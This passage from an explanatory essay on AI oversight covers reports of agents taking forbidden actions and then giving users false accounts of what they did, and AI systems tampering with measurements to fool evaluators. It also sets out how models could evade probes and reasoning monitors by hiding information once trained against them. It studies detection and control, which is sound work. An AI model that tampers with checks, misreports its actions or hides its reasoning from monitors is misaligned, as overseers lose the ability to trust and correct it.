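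The proof uses an agent that always maximises agreement with the evaluator. This agent gets a perfect score in training, so a method that could output any agent with a perfect score could output this one. The reasoning resembles the No Free Lunch theorem, since two possibilities fit all the evidence. Adding trusted checks would reduce the number of situations where the two goals disagree, but the proof still applies as long as one such situation remains.

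The theorem shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, which would be equally true if it did so half the time or once in a billion runs. The premise of indifference also already contains much of this conclusion. The paper calls a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. The theorem therefore would not cover developers who knew that their method favoured direct translators.

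One might hope that training prefers simple solutions and that honesty is simpler, but this isn't obvious. A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, and either could be simpler.

A more direct way to avoid indifference is to examine how the system calculates its answers. Two models may give the same answers on every training example but calculate them differently, and developers could use that difference to choose between them. The theorem rules out certainty only for methods that judge behaviour. The paper suggests interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a possible source of feedback. The developers would still have to recognise which calculation is honest.

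### What the text leaves out

A supervisor can collect more than the text of a model's answer, even without inspecting the model's internals. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The honest response is to state the conclusion if the study exists and to decline to answer if it doesn't. A system that sees only the question must behave the same way in both cases, so it can't be honest more than half the time in both.

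Letting the system look up documents removes that obstacle, but training the system is still a problem. If checking an answer takes too much effort, a supervisor gives true and invented answers the same reward, so training has no signal to distinguish them. Mason and Anand are concerned with the effort of checking, but the result would be the same if the evidence were compromised.

They also asked models from four families to report their confidence in their answers. The AUROC of this confidence is the chance that a randomly chosen accurate answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.28 to 0.36, which means models tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. A supervisor could reverse the scale and get 0.64 to 0.72, but a model that learned about this could change how it reports its confidence.

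The researchers then tried a by-product of the model's calculations. Before each word or part of a word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

entropy = − sum over continuations of (probability × log₂ probability)

Two equally likely continuations have an entropy of 1 bit, while two with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.08 bits. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for the length of the answer and at most 0.70 for combinations of several features of the text. When a supervisor could check only 10, 20 or 30 per cent of answers, choosing them by entropy worked 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points better than choosing them by the text.

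Mason and Anand argue that a model can't freely control this signal, because changing the probabilities also changes the answers. They claim this only for "standard training", which doesn't reward any particular level of entropy. The signal also failed on citations, an important type of answer. Models were more certain about invented citations than about real ones, so the invented ones had lower entropy.

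Entropy can reveal that a model is guessing, but the vault's AI isn't guessing if it has taped up a photograph. It could report that the diamond is safe with very little uncertainty about which words to use.

### Training a detector without examples of tampering

Information about the photograph may still be present in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it calculates. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. In its simplest form, it adds them up with different weights:

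score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where each h is an activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The difficulty is finding the right weights when nobody can supply examples of successful tampering with correct labels.

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to study this problem. Each case has several yes-or-no measurements. In the trusted cases, all the measurements are correct. When all the measurements in an untrusted case are positive, either the outcome is good (a "real positive") or something has falsified them all (a "fake positive").

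| Dataset | What a case contains | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program in which a protector and a robber act | Shine, hardness and printed description | Programs built only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target | Three ways of checking the money, with results predicted by GPT-4 | Stories in simple language, from a narrower set of prompts |
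| Text properties | A text and a list of rules for revising it | Whether the revised text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Texts with a restricted set of rules |
| Function correctness | A function, its description and 5 to 10 tests | Test results | Functions of four lines or fewer |

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector that ranks real positives above fake ones, using only the measurements and which cases were trusted. They used the true labels of the untrusted cases only to evaluate the detector and to train a comparison probe that shows roughly how well a detector could do.

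Their most successful idea relies on tampering that partly fails. If an AI fakes the picture from one camera but not from another, the two pictures conflict, which shows that something like tampering has happened. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from the trusted cases, which contain no tampering, then used it on cases where all the measurements were positive. On the vault programs, with a model of 350 million parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.93.

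Another probe learned to separate trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. It reached 0.91. A third method left the untrusted positive cases out of part of the training so that the model wouldn't learn to connect signs of tampering with a good overall result. It reached 0.89, but a simpler variant reached 0.90, so the method probably didn't work for the reason its designers had in mind. The paper says in one place that the best methods performed close to the probe with the true labels, and in another that they didn't.

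The other datasets were harder. The probe based on conflicting measurements beat the simple baselines on the stories and the text properties, but did much worse than was possible with the true labels. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. A wrong function can pass four tests and fail a fifth without any tampering, so conflicting results are not evidence of tampering there. The models also predicted the measurements poorly on text properties and function correctness, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 for predicting whether all of them would be positive, so they may not have had much knowledge to elicit.

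One failure on the stories closely resembles the human simulator. Some probes fitted only on the trusted cases ranked fake positives above real ones, with an AUROC clearly below 0.5. The labels on these easy cases were all correct, but the feature that matched them gave the wrong ranking on hard cases. Looking inside a model therefore doesn't remove the problem of generalisation, because someone still has to pick the right feature.

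### What the benchmark can tell developers now

The models were small and are now old, the researchers wrote the tampering actions for the vault themselves, and no system was trying to evade the detectors. Replacing Python's keywords with arbitrary letters hardly changed the results, so the detectors may have relied mostly on patterns that don't require understanding Python. Those patterns might not exist in real tampering.

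The approach also has trouble telling failed tampering from successful tampering. If the AI stops a burglar from faking the camera feed, the signs of his attempt look much the same as if he had succeeded, so a detector might penalise the AI for protecting the cameras.

A more basic objection is that even perfect tampering detection can't provide a good reward without several measurements that would be reliable if nobody interfered with them. Such measurements rarely exist for the tasks that matter most. A power plant has meters, bills and customers who notice outages, but a long-term research plan has nothing comparable. Roger and colleagues expect tampering detection to be enough for a wide range of concrete, short-term outcomes, but they concede that it wouldn't help with safety research if people could recognise good work only once the whole problem was solved.

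If an action is irreversible, the detector has to work before the AI takes it. The owners could ask for a plan's predicted measurements and reject the plan if those predictions seem to depend on tampering. This could catch tampering before the diamond is lost, but a rare mistake could still lose it.

### Agents that misreport what they did

More recent work has studied agents that break rules without being scripted to do so. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses 24 types of task, such as exporting data or granting access, with simulated tools. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether a critical action is allowed.

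Four models with publicly available weights took the forbidden action in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes after seeing the decisive fact. Between 5 and 71 per cent of the reports they then gave to the user were false, depending on the model. In many cases, the agent acted first, then asked for permission as if it had not yet done anything. When permission was refused, it reported that it had been unable to complete the task. Inserting a true log of the agent's actions just before the report reduced the rate of false reports in these cases only from 80 to 71 per cent, so better information alone didn't make the reports honest.

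The researchers trained probes to forecast violations and false reports before the agent wrote them:

| What the probe forecasts | When it reads the activations | AUROC | Compared with monitors that read text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later violation | Just after the decisive fact appears | 0.58 | Slightly better |
| A violation | Just before the agent writes the command | 0.94 | About equal to a text classifier, slightly worse than a monitor that reads the reasoning |
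| A false report | Just before the report | 0.745 | No clear difference overall |

The probe was thus strongest when the agent had already written out its plan, and a monitor could do as well by reading it. The probe did better than the monitor when the researchers told agents to leave permissions out of their written reasoning, which is easier for a model than removing that information from its internal calculations. In that case, the probe's AUROC for forecasting false reports was 0.16 higher than that of the monitor reading the reasoning, although the uncertainty was large (0.01 to 0.28).

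Just before the command, the probe flagged 84 to 98 per cent of violations and 7 to 14 per cent of the same kinds of action when they were allowed. Its usefulness depends on how common violations are. If 10 of every 1,000 critical actions are forbidden, a probe that flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only one alarm in twelve is then correct.

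Fayyazi and colleagues could train these probes because their simulated environment logged every violation, and a judge could compare each report with the log. The vault's owners have no such log. The probes carried over to types of task that were not in their training data, with an AUROC of 0.81 for violations, so the owners might train a probe in a simulation and use it in the vault. This assumes that the AI represents a forbidden action in much the same way in both places.

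### Using a probe as the reward

If a probe can read what a model knows, developers can also train the model on the probe's score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false factual claims by Gemma 3, a language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searches the web and checks the claims in Gemma's answers.
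2. The researchers train probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce those verdicts cheaply.
3. When a probe flags a claim as doubtful, Gemma has to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Other probes score the withdrawal or correction. Training rewards Gemma for this score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model being more accurate on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore requires the probes to keep running after training. Using the same probes and inserting corrections already reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 31 per cent.

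The detecting probes caught 56 per cent of false claims, and the trained model fixed or withdrew 58 per cent of those, or about a third of all its false claims. It did this while making about as many factual claims as before. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro supply them by searching the web would have cost an estimated $344,064.

One comparison supports the idea that models have information they do not report. The researchers had Gemma write 256 responses to each false claim, then selected one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10. Selection with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information about which responses were good that its ratings did not reflect.

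But the probes learned from Gemini's verdicts, including any mistakes in them, and the final evaluation used the same tools. Gemini is the evaluator in the sense of Theorem 5.1, and training on its verdicts could reward claims that fool it. A web search usually provides a good independent check on factual questions, but the vault's owners couldn't use one to find out whether tonight's picture is real.

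### Can the signal survive being trained against?

A probe reads one pattern in a model's activations, and the model may be able to keep the same information in another. In a toy example, tampering sets two activations to 1, and the probe reads only the first. Honest work earns a reward of 0.6, tampering earns 1, and training subtracts the probe's reading from the reward.

| Behaviour | Reading of the probe | Reward after the penalty |
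|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tampering, with both activations at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering, with only the second activation at 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than visible tampering, but hidden tampering earns the most. Whether training produces hidden tampering depends on how easily the model can rearrange its activations and still do the task. Honesty may be easier to learn, especially early in training.

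To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes during training on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read what the trained model had written. Training could change the text but not how the copy represented it. They found that the model learned to be accurate more easily than it learned to fool the probes, at least over 360 training steps, though they acknowledge that more optimisation could change this. When they later ran the probes on the trained model's own activations, the success rates were essentially the same.

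The drawback of this precaution is that the frozen copy has only the information it can infer from the text and its earlier training. That is enough for most facts about history or biology, which the original model had already learned. But if the vault's AI discovers a new way to fool the camera and never mentions it, the copy may have no information about the trick. A probe on the AI's own activations could detect it, but training can rearrange those activations.

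The reasoning that many language models write out before they act has the same weakness. A monitor can check it for plans to tamper, but researchers have found that it can omit what influenced a decision, and that training against a monitor can make it less revealing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Developers can protect a probe by keeping its readings out of the reward and using it only to test finished models. Even then, if they discard every model that fails and train another, they select to some extent for models that tamper undetected. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models tamper, and the test passes 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the honest ones. It then passes 90 models that tamper and 90 that don't, so a model that passes still has an even chance of being one that tampers. If the developers also adjust their training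 after each failure until a model passes, they are training against the probe, though more slowly than if its readings were part of the reward.
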